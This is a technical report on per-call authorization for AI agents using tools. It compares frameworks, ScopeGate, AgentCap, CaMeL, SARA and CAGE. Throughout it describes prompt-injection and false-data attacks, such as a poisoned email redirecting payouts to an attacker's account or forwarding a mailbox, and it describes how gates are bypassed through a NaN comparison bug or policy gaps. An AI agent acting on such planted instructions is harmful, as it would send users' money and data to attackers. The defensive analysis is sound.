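Many developers use a framework instead of writing the agent loop themselves. A framework is a library that passes the model's tool calls to the right code, and it could check each call at that point, whatever the server does. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three frameworks to see whether, before a proposed call runs, anything compares its argument values with a policy and blocks the call if the check fails.

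| Framework | What it limits by default | What it does with the model's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | The tools available to the agent | Commonly checks their format, then runs the tool |
| LlamaIndex | The tools available to the agent | Passes them to the tool if its name exists |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The permitted actions, along with the scope of the Stripe key | Forwards values such as the amount, customer and redirect address |

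All three limit which tools the agent can use, but none checks argument values against a policy by default. A format check can reject a malformed account number, but it would accept an attacker's account number that is as well formed as a supplier's.

In a test with a simulated merchant account, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed the account receiving the merchant's payouts to acct_ATTACKER_999. LangChain executed the call through its normal procedure. His own authorization gate, ScopeGate, refused the same call. Because he wrote the call himself, the test shows how LangChain handles a bad call, but not how often a model would propose one.

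Developers can add the missing check. LangChain offers a component that pauses for human approval, and developers can build a similar step into their own LlamaIndex tools. The frameworks leave this to developers, which is defensible because a general-purpose library can't know which accounts a merchant trusts. But it is a risky default for a toolkit that moves money, because a developer who has listed the permitted actions and restricted the Stripe key may reasonably think no further check is needed.

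One researcher conducted the audit, and he was also presenting his own remedy. It covers specific versions of the public code, so later releases may behave differently. He tested no live service, didn't examine how Stripe's remote MCP server works internally, and doesn't claim that the frameworks contain a registered security vulnerability. His finding about the defaults is still fairly solid, because anyone can check it by reading the same code. An audit of libraries can't show how many companies run agents without adding a check of their own.

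### Why grant authority per connection at all?

The most obvious advantage of connection-level grants is that they interrupt people less. Someone who asks an assistant to sort 200 files doesn't want to approve 200 calls. Tabata points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) that agents may keep working long after the user's last message and may need further permissions as they learn more. Refresh tokens and step-up authorization suit this kind of work. A system that needed a person to approve each call would stop whenever the user was away, although a gate that applies fixed rules would not.

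Companies also already have systems to manage such grants. Many run OAuth and a central identity provider, the service employees use to log in to everything else. Tabata argues that MCP needs consistent use of established identity and access management practices, not a fundamentally new model. This helps security teams considerably, because they can use the logs, staff and procedures they already have.

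An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization builds on these systems. Without it, each employee has to approve each client for each server, so a company with 300 employees and 20 servers could need 6,000 approvals even if everyone used only one client. According to Descope, the employee logs in as usual and the client asks the company's identity provider for access to a server. The provider applies the administrator's policy and issues a signed statement. The server's authorization server verifies the statement and issues its own token with the appropriate scopes. Employees no longer see consent pages for approved connections, and administrators can grant or revoke access in one place. Descope sells a product that supports the extension, but the reduction in approvals follows from the design.

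Revoking a single grant cuts off everything that depends on it. That is useful after a laptop theft, but much less convenient when only one task has gone wrong. According to the Model Context Protocol, revoking a token with maximum privileges disrupts every workflow that uses it, which may well make an administrator hesitate to revoke it. A single broad scope also makes the logs less informative, because they show that the agent had full access but not what the user wanted from each operation.

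These advantages remain if a company also checks each call. It could use its identity provider to decide which agents may connect to the payments server, and a gate to decide which payments they may make. With only the first check, an administrator can keep the sales team's assistant off the payments server. But if the finance team's assistant has a token that covers payments in general, it can still pay any account that a poisoned invoice names.

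## How is a single tool call authorized?

To stop the finance assistant from paying an attacker, something has to check the account before the money is sent. Saltzer and Schroeder stated the general rule in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They called this complete mediation and considered it the main foundation of a protection system.

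An MCP server that validates the token on every request still checks only whether the token covers payments. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A broad token is much like a remembered result because it records a single approval.

To apply complete mediation to a tool call, a gate has to check the tool, the resource and the arguments together. For example, a routine change to where a payment company sends a merchant's income and a change that steals that income are the same action on the same resource, the merchant's payout settings. They differ in the account number in the arguments.

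### Why is a valid call not a permitted one?

A tool's schema describes the arguments it accepts, including their names and types. Validating a call against the schema checks only the format, so in Mellafe Zuvic's payout test it would accept both the merchant's own acct_MERCHANT_001 and acct_ATTACKER_999. Checking that the account exists wouldn't help either if the attacker has opened a real one with the same payment company.

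A developer could make the merchant's own account the only value the schema accepts. That would work, but the schema would then contain a permission rule, and someone would have to decide which accounts belong in it. If the system checks only the tool's name and an ordinary schema, the model supplies both the action and, in effect, the proof that the action is authorized.

### How does ScopeGate decide?

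ScopeGate is ordinary code and doesn't use a language model. It receives the proposed call, a policy from the operator, and some context from the application that the model can't alter. Suppose the model has read a poisoned email and proposes update_payout_account with acct_ATTACKER_999. ScopeGate makes these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. **Is the tool in the policy?** The payout tool is, so the gate continues. It would deny an unlisted tool or a misspelled name.
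2. **Does each restricted argument have an allowed value?** The policy's set of verified accounts contains only acct_MERCHANT_001. The gate denies the call here, and the tool never runs.
3. **If the tool moves money, is the amount within the ceiling?** With a ceiling of $200, for example, a refund of $150 would pass and one of $15,000 would not.
4. **If the policy requires an idempotency key, is there one?** This is a unique identifier that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The key must come from the trusted context.

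ScopeGate allows the call only if it passes every applicable check. A change to acct_MERCHANT_001 would pass the second check, and ScopeGate would allow it if any required key was present.

The published procedure denies unlisted tools by default, but its second check covers only the arguments that the operator has chosen to restrict. If an operator restricts the account but forgets a redirect address, an attacker can still set that address. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so it would not stop an agent from making 50 refunds of $150.

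Lists of exact values work well for a merchant's own payout accounts, which are few and rarely change, but less well for email recipients, because people often write to someone new.

### Why must errors deny?

An earlier prototype of ScopeGate had a bug that let some calls through. Its money check compared the amount with the ceiling in the obvious way:

deny if amount > ceiling

Most programming languages have a special numeric value called NaN, for "not a number", which represents the result of an undefined calculation. Any test of whether NaN is greater than another number comes out false. A call with NaN as its amount was therefore not above the ceiling, and the prototype didn't deny it. Mellafe Zuvic found the bug with his own suite of attempted bypasses and reversed the test:

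allow only if amount is finite and 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling

This version of the code rejects NaN, infinite amounts, and values such as true and false, which some languages treat as the numbers 1 and 0.

The bug illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which is that designers should specify when to grant access, not when to refuse it. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually causes a refusal, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a rule that refuses access usually lets something through and may go unnoticed because everything appears to work.

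For the same reason, ScopeGate treats any error in the gate itself as a denial. In Python, for instance, looking up a list in a set of account numbers raises an error, because a set can't contain lists. If the application logged the error and then ran the call anyway, an attacker would only need to get the model to propose a list instead of a string.

This also means that a damaged policy file would stop legitimate refunds. But a merchant will probably hear within the hour if all refunds are failing, and may not find out until the end of the month that income is going to a stranger.

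### What is in a capability token?

ScopeGate returns a decision but gives the agent no credential. AgentCap, proposed in *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), issues a new token for each approved request. This design follows the capability tradition that Hardy favored, in which the credential itself specifies what its holder may use.

AgentCap's token has 13 fields, several of which exist for record-keeping. The most important are the following, with values based on the paper's sample policy for a tool that sends money:

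| Field | Value in the banking example |
|---|---|
| Action and resource | Write, on the bank account's transfers |
| Declared intent | Pay a bill or send a payment |
| Agent and session | Those for which the policy engine issued the token |
| Expiry | 30 seconds after issue |
| Budget | One call |

When the model proposes a payment, a wrapper around the tools passes the request to a policy engine, which issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

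- The tool is in the policy's catalog.
- The declared intent is one that the policy permits for the tool.
- Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient, have support from a trusted source.
- The agent is not in a sandbox because of earlier suspicious behavior.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds valid tokens for any prerequisite, such as reading the balance.
- The new token would not give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions.

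The intent check offers limited protection because the model declares the intent itself, so a misled agent can declare that it is paying a bill. The check does prevent the agent from using a token issued for one declared purpose under a different one.

The trust score can also block legitimate payments. It starts at 0.8 by default, and each anomalous outcome, including a denial, multiplies it by 0.7. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so one denied call would lower the starting score to 0.56 and block payments. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap to 1, raising the score from t to t + 0.01(1 − t), so the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay again. An attacker who couldn't steal money might still stop a company from paying its bills by planting text that provokes a single denial. The operator can change these settings, and probably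 should for an agent that reads email from strangers.

### What happens when the agent uses the token?

The policy engine signs the token with a private key, and a separate gateway verifies the signature with the matching public key. The gateway can recognize a genuine token without contacting the policy engine or needing the private key that creates new tokens. It also checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that it has calls left in its budget, and that its agent, action and resource match the request.

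Suppose the gateway accepts a payment two seconds after the policy engine issues the token. If the agent tries to use the token again a second later, the gateway refuses because no calls remain on it, even though it doesn't expire for another 27 seconds. If the agent never makes the payment, the token expires unused. The gateway has to count calls because the signature can't show how many remain.

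The listed fields don't include the recipient or the amount. The policy engine checks the arguments before it issues the token, but the token permits one write to the account's transfers, so the protection depends on the wrapper sending the gateway the same arguments that the policy engine approved. This is consistent with Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's design, which treats the wrapper as trusted, but a developer who copied only the token format would lose much of the protection.

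A budget of one also applies to each token rather than the whole session. None of the seven conditions depends on how many payments the agent has already made, so after one payment the agent can request a token for another, though each request still goes through a new check.

### Can one agent pass its authority to another?

Some systems have a supervisor agent that divides work among other agents. If the supervisor gave a worker its own broad credential, a poisoned result that misled the worker could use everything the supervisor was allowed to do. AgentCap lets the supervisor issue the worker a new token derived from its own, under these conditions:

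a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Here a is the action, r the resource, b the budget, e the expiry time and d the number of further times the holder may delegate. The prime marks the worker's token. The worker gets the same action on the same resource, with no more calls and no later expiry than the supervisor. Because d must fall with each delegation, the chain must end.

Each agent in the chain signs the token it passes on. The gateway checks the signature and restrictions on every token, from the worker's back to the one the policy engine issued, and confirms that none has been revoked. A worker can't use authority from another session, and a message from the supervisor doesn't give the worker any permission.

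The conditions compare each child token only with its parent, so on their own they would allow a supervisor with a budget of one call to give three workers a budget of one call each. A system that must allow only one payment in total also has to count all the workers' calls together. The supervisor can't narrow the resource either. If its token covers all transfers from an account, so does the worker's, though the worker's may allow less time and fewer calls.

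### How much could a misled agent do?

A hypothetical example shows how much these limits help. A user asks an assistant to forward one invoice to an accountant. The mailbox contains 10,000 messages, including a poisoned one with instructions to forward everything to an attacker. In this example, the model follows those instructions completely, each call forwards one message, and the mail service accepts three calls a second.

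| What the assistant's permission allows | What the attacker could receive |
|---|---|
| Any message to any address for an hour | All 10,000 messages |
| Any message to any address for 30 seconds | About 90 messages |
| Any message to any address, one call only | Any one message |
| Any message to any address for an hour, with a token that works only with the assistant's key | All 10,000 messages |
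| The invoice to the accountant, once | Nothing |

The last row is correct only if the permission names the right invoice and the right accountant. If the poisoned message had replaced the accountant's address before the gate checked the call, the attacker would receive the invoice, but that is still one message instead of 10,000.

A shorter lifetime reduces the number of messages an attacker can take, but the attacker can still choose which 90. It also helps much less if the client renews the token automatically. A call budget sets a firm limit, but one message may be enough if it contains a contract or a password-reset link. In one of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's controlled scenarios, a baseline with only a lifetime and a budget allowed eight calls before its budget ran out, because neither limit distinguishes a legitimate call from a malicious one. Distinguishing them requires a restriction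 on the message and the recipient.

### Does it help to bind a token to a key?

Anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies a way to prevent this. The client creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the client sends a short proof signed with the private key. A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it because they can't produce the proof.

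This benefits connectors, whose tokens pass through many systems. But it doesn't stop a misled agent, because no token has been stolen. When the model proposes to forward 10,000 messages, the assistant's own software sends the requests and signs a valid proof for each.

Fett and colleagues say the proof is not enough by itself to decide access. They also acknowledge that an attacker who can run code inside the client can use the key without copying it. With prompt injection, an attacker can do the same without running code.

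The proof covers the request's HTTP method, its web address without any query part, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token, but not the body of the request. MCP clients normally send all of a server's tool calls to the same address and put the arguments in the body, so the proofs for reading a file and deleting it cover the same method and address. The standard lets developers add more of the request to the proof. That would help detect tampering on the way to the server, but the client would still sign whatever the model had proposed.

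### Could existing credentials carry narrower permissions?

AgentCap uses its own token, but older designs can also express narrow permissions. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats. Someone with a macaroon for a whole mailbox could add "only message 4711", "only to the accountant" and "only before 14:05", then give the restricted macaroon to an agent.

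Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a piece of text to produce a code that nobody without the key can compute. The service starts with a secret k and an identifier, and each new code becomes the key for the next:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first caveat)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second caveat)

The agent receives the identifier, both caveats and s₂. It can add a third caveat by using s₂ as the key. It would need s₁ to remove the second caveat, and it can't work out s₁ from s₂. The service knows k, so it can recompute the chain and then check that the request satisfies every caveat.

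This kind of delegation is more flexible than AgentCap's because a caveat can narrow the resource or an argument as well as the time. Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons to be as efficient and easy to deploy as web cookies. An application could narrow its credential before each tool call without asking anyone for a new one. But it would have to keep the original credential away from the agent, since a misled agent with both could use the broader one. A caveat that limits a macaroon to one use works only if the service records which macaroons it has already accepted.

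*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396) defines an OAuth parameter called authorization_details, which lets a client describe the permission it wants as structured data, in more detail than a scope such as mail:send allows. A client could request permission to send message 4711 to the accountant, and the authorization server could issue a token for that alone.

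The client needs to know how to describe the request, though. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, January 2026 draft) notes that the standard gives clients no way to discover this, and proposes a machine-readable format in which servers could publish it. The gap is a particular problem for general-purpose assistants.

Even with a common format, the authorization server needs enough information to judge what it is approving. A server that handles logins for thousands of companies may have no record of what message 4711 is or whether this user should send it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau et al., 2026) accepts that detailed tokens help when the authorization service has the agent's assignment and every service behind it can enforce the result, but says the credential an agent actually receives may still cover far more than that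 assignment.

### Should the check happen at issue or at use?

If a server issues a token that contains the detailed decision, the service receiving it can often verify it without contacting another server. This is fast, and the token can pass through several services. But the decision can become outdated before the token expires. If a company removes an accountant from its approved recipients at 14:00, an hour-long token issued at 13:59 may work until 14:59 unless someone revokes it and the service checks for revocations. A 30-second token limits this delay to at most 30 seconds.

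If a service decides whether to authorize a call when the call arrives, it can use current information. A mail service, for example, can also look up which message a number refers to. But the service has to evaluate every call, usually without access to the conversation that led to it, and another service can't easily verify the decision later.

AgentCap combines the two by checking the arguments when a token is issued and the budget, expiry and revocation when it is used. This seems sensible for payments, but for searches of a public website, a simple token that lasts an hour may well be enough. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median of less than a tenth of a millisecond to issue a token and about the same to verify it, so the checks add almost no delay. Waiting for a person's approval or a slow policy service would add far more.

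### Where should the gate go?

Developers can put ScopeGate inside the agent's application, run it as a separate program on the same machine, or place it in a central gateway. Mellafe Zuvic tested only the version inside the application. He argues that location doesn't affect security as long as every call with side effects passes through the gate and the policy stays out of the model's reach.

The condition is harder to meet in some locations than in others. A gate inside the application can easily access the user's request, but each developer has to install it. If the agent can also run programs and read the service's key from a settings file, it can bypass the gate and call the service directly. A central gateway can cover many agents, but it may have less information about what each user wants.

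Millstone and colleagues, who work at the data company Redpanda, keep the service's credential behind the gate, so that the agent never holds it. A call can then do only what both layers permit:

t ∈ T(C) ∩ T(Π)

where t is what actually happens, T(C) is everything the credential allows, and T(Π) is everything the gate's decision allows. They also warn that removing a tool from the agent's list isn't enough, because the gate must still check any tool that remains callable.

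The gate has to identify which agent made the call. Saltzer and Schroeder made dependable identification part of complete mediation. In Redpanda's design, the platform attaches the agent's identity outside the call's arguments. If the agent supplied its identity in the arguments, a sales agent could claim to be the finance agent and receive its more permissive policy.

Besides allowing or denying a call, Redpanda's gate can narrow a database query before sending it, remove confidential fields from the result, or hold the call until someone outside the agent decides. If no one decides before the hold expires, the gate denies the call. The released prototype can hold a call but can't resume it after approval. The company says its production system resumes approved calls, but the paper's tests don't cover that system.

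Filtering a result requires knowing its structure, and many MCP tools don't declare one. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers had an output schema. A company that wants to remove salaries from the other tools' results would have to supply the missing schemas and keep them up to date.

The designs also differ in whether they explain a refusal to the agent. Redpanda's gate returns a failure without a reason, which gives an attacker little help in getting around the policy. AgentCap returns the reason, so the agent can look for a permitted way to finish the user's task. For example, an agent told that it must read the balance before paying a bill can do so and try again, but without that explanation it may give up or repeat the same call.

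## Which values from a tool result may a permitted call use?

The agent sending Alice the quarterly report needs the file's identifier from a search result, but it must not take a second recipient from the same result. An authorization gate therefore has to check each value in a call separately, even when the values come from the same source.

In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, a tool result may fill in details of an action the user has already authorized, such as which file to send. It may not expand that authority by adding an operation, a recipient, a permission or any other external effect.

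Which values a permitted call may use depends on the user's request. If the user asks the agent to send the report to everyone on the project's contact list, an agent that takes ten addresses from the list is only filling in what the user asked for. A user can also tell an agent to carry out whatever an email says. The paper treats that case as out of scope because the user has handed the decision to the email's sender.

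### What does argument provenance record?

To apply this distinction, a gate needs argument provenance, a record of which source supplied each value in a call. In the simplest version of the task, Alice's address came from the user and the file's identifier came from a search. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, describes them as especially important because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted values.

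The gate also needs a rule about which sources may supply which arguments. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. The paper's system, PACT, therefore gives each argument a role. Recipients, web addresses and file paths are targets, and message text is content. A web page may supply content but not a target, a command or a password.

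Agents often combine values from several sources. PACT then keeps all the sources and the lowest level of trust:

O = O₁ ∪ O₂ and τ = min(τ₁, τ₂)

where O is the set of sources and τ the trust level. An email body that joins the user's greeting to a summary of the page has both sources and only the page's trust. That is acceptable for a body. If the agent built the recipient's address from a name the user typed and a domain it found on the page, the same calculation would block the call.

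Finding the source of a value is hard because a language model rewrites what it reads. PACT looks for exact matches, then applies rules for common transformations, and uses a language model for whatever remains. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right provenance to 77.4%. When the source is uncertain, PACT defaults to the less trusted one, which means many of its mistakes will probably block a legitimate call rather than allow an attack. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) similarly treats a value as attacker-supplied if it can't identify the source.

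PACT makes an exception when a trusted check, such as a lookup in the company's own directory, certifies an address that came from a web page. The certificate records the original source and covers only the specified role, so an address certified as a recipient can't later be used as a password or a command.

### How does CaMeL separate the plan from the data?

Much of this work goes back to CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues describe it in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the report task would go roughly like this:

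1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program searches for the report, extracts its identifier and sends the file to Alice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the search.
3. The quarantined model reads the results and returns the identifier. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the identifier with labels that record its sources and who may read it.
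5. Before sending the file, the interpreter runs a policy function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

The planning model never reads the planted request for a second copy, and the program it has already written contains no second recipient. The planted text could still lead the quarantined model to return the wrong identifier, and Alice would then receive the wrong file. Separating the models protects the sequence of actions but not the values in them, so CaMeL adds the labels and policies.

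Suppose the user instead asks the agent to message Bob, whose address appears only in a chat channel. Nikolaou and colleagues use a similar plan as an example, and one of their sample rules forbids direct messages to untrusted recipients. In their scheme, anything the quarantined model returns has the lowest trust. The rule would therefore block messages to an address substituted by an attacker, but also messages to the real Bob.

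A CaMeL policy receives the labels for each argument of a call, so it can treat an email's recipient differently from its body if a developer writes a rule for the recipient alone. Fan and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they criticize CaMeL for judging a call as a whole, which would make this distinction impossible.

### What followed CaMeL?

A plan written in advance is least suitable when the user doesn't know the steps. If the user says "do what the client's email asks", the steps are in untrusted text. In FIDES, a related design, the planning model produces one action at a time without seeing the contents of tool results. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), both designs are fundamentally limited when untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions.

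Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for every banner, login page and failed click in advance. Its plans contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average. CaMeL's plans contained about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simple tools such as email and banking. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tried to make such plans more dependable by merging five candidate plans into one, which raised the number of tasks completed at the first attempt from 78 to 105 out of 361.

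Nikolaou and colleagues address another problem. CaMeL checks a call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may analyze a security alert for an hour before the interpreter refuses the last step because it lacks an approval. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a finite model and checks each rule on every path through the model before any tool runs. If a rule fails, CaMeLoT gives the planner the path that broke it, so the planner can add the missing approval. This check can establish that a recipient will come from a retrieved message, but not that the address will be the right one, because the agent hasn't retrieved the message yet.

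*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the approach to systems with several agents, where planted text that one agent reads from a database can reach another agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult even in restricted Python, partly because errors can change which instructions run next.

### How does AgentCap protect an argument?

AgentCap, which issues a token for each approved call, lets the agent plan as it goes. The policy writer lists the arguments that need protection, such as the recipient of a payment, and marks each source as trusted or untrusted. The trusted sources are the user's instruction and selected fields that the application controls. Free text from emails, documents and web pages is untrusted.

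While the agent works, AgentCap records which values each source has provided. It rejects a protected argument if only untrusted content supports it. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's example, a transaction record contains a planted instruction to transfer money to an attacker. The recipient appears in no trusted source, so AgentCap refuses the token.

A value doesn't become suspect just because it also appears in untrusted text. If the user asks to pay a particular account and a supplier's email contains the same account number, AgentCap accepts the number because the user supplied it too.

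This rule doesn't require judging whether a text is malicious, and it works the same way every time. But it depends on the labels. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests, some attacks got through because the policy didn't protect the argument the attacker chose, or because the attacker's value came from an unlabeled field. They accurately call these policy gaps rather than enforcement failures, but such gaps can still send a user's money to the wrong account. They leave for future work the tracking of provenance through an agent's long-term memory, where a planted address might be stored one day and used the next.

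### How does SARA stop a suggestion from becoming permission?

SARA, the system proposed in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, distinguishes values that merely appear in a document from values in instructions to the agent. An address in a contact list is ordinary data, but the same address is part of a suggested action when it appears in the sentence "forward the report to this address."

At the start of a task, SARA turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects, their scope and any values the user gave. A language model called the Action Probe then reads each tool result without seeing the user's goal. If the text could prompt a specific tool call on its own, SARA records the tool, argument and value. It doesn't reject the text, because a legitimate email may also ask for something.

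SARA separately keeps a history of the calls that it allowed and that succeeded. Once any result has suggested an action, every later call with real effects must pass this test:

allow only if G ∧ C ∧ A

G means the call is within the contract. C means the objects the call depends on came from earlier permitted calls that served the task. A means every argument has acceptable support, which can come from the user, the history or a harmless default.

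An attacker can exploit the history. Suppose a planted request names an address, and the agent saves that address in a draft and later reads the draft. The address now comes from a successful call to the user's own mailbox. Under SARA's No-History-Promotion rule, if a result first suggested the address as a recipient, its later appearance in the history doesn't count as support. The agent can still use the address if the user's request independently supports it. Removing this rule raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 0.06% to 0.65%.

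### Who may receive the quarterly report?

Suppose the user writes, "Find the quarterly report and send it to alice@example.com and to the auditor named in the project brief." The brief is a document on the user's drive and gives the auditor's address as priya@audit.example. The agent reads the brief and then searches for the report. The search returns the identifier Q3-0417, along with a planted request to send a copy to attacker@example.com. SARA would probably treat the values as follows:

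- The user typed Alice's address, so it has the user's support.
- The identifier Q3-0417 came from a search that served the task, so it has the history's support.
- The auditor's address appears only in the brief. The user authorized the auditor as a recipient, and the brief fills in the address, so the history supports that too.
- The attacker's address appears first in a suggested action. Neither the user nor the contract supports it, and no later appearance in the history can help. SARA rejects the call if this address is among the recipients.

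The auditor's case depends on how the brief is worded. If the brief said "please send quarterly reports to priya@audit.example" instead of listing her as a contact, the Action Probe would record her address as a suggested recipient. The history could then no longer support the address, and SARA might refuse a recipient the user wanted. Taken literally, the same rule could let an attacker obstruct the task by including Q3-0417 in the planted request. SARA returns the reason for a refusal, so the agent could ask the user to confirm the address or the file.

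The other systems would treat the same values differently. The table shows how, assuming that the CaMeL policy forbids untrusted recipients and the AgentCap policy protects the recipient argument.

| Value | CaMeL | AgentCap | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's address, from the user | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Q3-0417, from the search | Allows, if the policy accepts identifiers from searches | Allows, if the policy leaves identifiers unprotected or trusts that field | Allows |
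| The auditor's address, from the brief | Denies | Denies, unless the policy trusts that field | Allows, if the brief only lists it |
| The attacker's address, from the planted request | Never adds it as a recipient | Denies | Denies |

A company could make AgentCap accept the auditor by marking the brief's contact field as trusted. This is reasonable if only the project's manager can edit the field, but risky if anyone with the link to the brief can. Someone has to know who can edit the field, and keep the label up to date.

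SARA avoids some of this work by using language models to judge what the user authorized and what a text suggests, but those judgments can be wrong. The models also cost money to run. In the SARA paper's tests with GPT-4o-mini, an agent under attack used 1.9 times as much input text with SARA as without a defense on AgentDojo, and 2.2 times as much on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds as it works. The figures for CaMeL were 2.1 and 1.7. CaMeL completed fewer ordinary tasks than SARA in all four comparisons, as one would expect, since its design restricts what retrieved information can do. AgentCap's check requires no extra language model, but someone has to write and maintain its policy.

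### What if a permitted source returns false data?

The attacker could leave out the planted request and edit the brief to list attacker@example.com as the auditor's address. The address would look like ordinary contact information. If no other result had suggested an action, SARA wouldn't start its full review, and the report would go to the attacker. The paper says that SARA doesn't address vulnerabilities that involve only data. A CaMeL or AgentCap policy that rejects untrusted recipients would block the false address, but it would have blocked the real one for the same reason.

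A policy author can recognize a recipient as sensitive, but forbidding a tool from supplying a price or an account status is much harder, because the agent called the tool to get that information. In *TradeTrap* (2025), a hijacked data tool gave a trading agent false prices and news while its tool for placing trades worked normally, and the agent's strategy became incoherent. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes an agent that had to list the doors an employee named Emma could open. When the agent asked for Emma's passkey, a malicious tool returned John's. The next database query was valid and ran without an error, but it listed the doors John could open.

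False data can also select an action from a plan that the attacker can't change. Suppose a CaMeL program pays a supplier if its account is active and otherwise holds the payment. An attacker who falsifies the status can't add a new action, but can make the program pay when it should hold the payment. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A single false yes-or-no answer is enough to do it, so an optional exception in FIDES warrants caution. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that FIDES can let yes-or-no answers and other values with few possibilities pass a policy because each can have only a limited influence. FIDES's own evaluation didn't use this exception.

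Choi, Kim and colleagues conclude in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) that separating instructions from data generally doesn't stop false data, but that tracking the data can help if the policy is detailed enough. Provenance can show that a status came from the supplier database, but not that the database is right.

Asking the agent to check its data helps only if the check reaches a correct source. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the output of data-analysis tools without changing the underlying tables. In one example, the tool attached the highest revenue to the wrong store. Depending on the agent framework, agents answered 92% to 99% of 118 questions correctly when the tools returned correct data, but their success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when a tool returned false data. If only the first result was false, running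 the task again recovered many of the right answers. When later results could be false too, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong answer. The tables usually had fewer than a dozen rows, and the agents only answered questions, but an agent that names the wrong store in an answer might also pay the wrong store.

### When may an agent act on a record that could be wrong?

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proposes a stricter test to handle small errors in structured records. An ordinary gate checks whether an action is safe if the record is exactly right, while CAGE checks whether it would be safe for every record that could plausibly be the correct one. If it wouldn't be, a person reviews the action.

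In the paper's example, an agent tries to approve a transaction. Its record shows a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check, and the company approves credit-check scores of up to 0.60. But the source label may be out of date, and the score may come from a sanctions screen, for which the limit is 0.52. The correct score may also differ from the recorded one by up to 0.10.

| What might be wrong | Test | Result |
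|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 ≤ 0.60 | Pass |
| The score | 0.56 ≤ 0.60 | Pass |
| The source | 0.46 ≤ 0.52 | Pass |
| The score and the source | 0.56 ≤ 0.52 | Fail |

A gate that tested each kind of error separately would approve the transaction, even though both errors together could make it unsafe. CAGE tests the combinations:

allow only if x + ε ≤ q(s′) for every s′ in N(s)

Here x is the recorded score, ε is the largest error allowed for, N(s) is the set of sources the record might actually have, and q(s′) is the limit for each source s′ in that set. The full method also handles records with several numbers and more complicated rules.

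The same structure exists outside finance. French social housing has income ceilings that vary by zone, with gaps of €5,029 to €34,543 between them, so a wrong zone combined with a slightly wrong income could make an ineligible household appear eligible. Delattre and colleagues generated 1,773 such cases from the published rules. A gate that treated each record as exact approved all of them, and CAGE approved none. Their searches found no documented case in a deployed agent system, so how often this happens in practice is unknown.

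CAGE's certificate covers one decision and holds only if the actual errors stay within the stated limits. Delattre and colleagues normally allow for one wrong category, such as the source, and a numerical error of 0.10 on their scale. They chose these limits by introducing faults into the software that assembles records. Errors from stale source labels stayed within the limits, but swapped fields and confused record keys produced larger errors, which other validation has to catch.

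In replayed card data, records had reached the permitted numerical error by the time they were about ten seconds old. As the researchers accepted older records, wrong approvals across the whole system rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, although the certificate made no mistakes within its limits. They recommend recomputing the values while the agent works.

The guarantee is also strongest when the company's rule is code that CAGE can test directly. For a judgment such as "does this look like fraud?", CAGE has to use a trained model in place of the rule. It can then certify that the model's answer is stable under small errors, but not that the answer is correct. CAGE is cautious even when the rule is code. In a set of card transactions, it cleared only 57% of decisions without human review.

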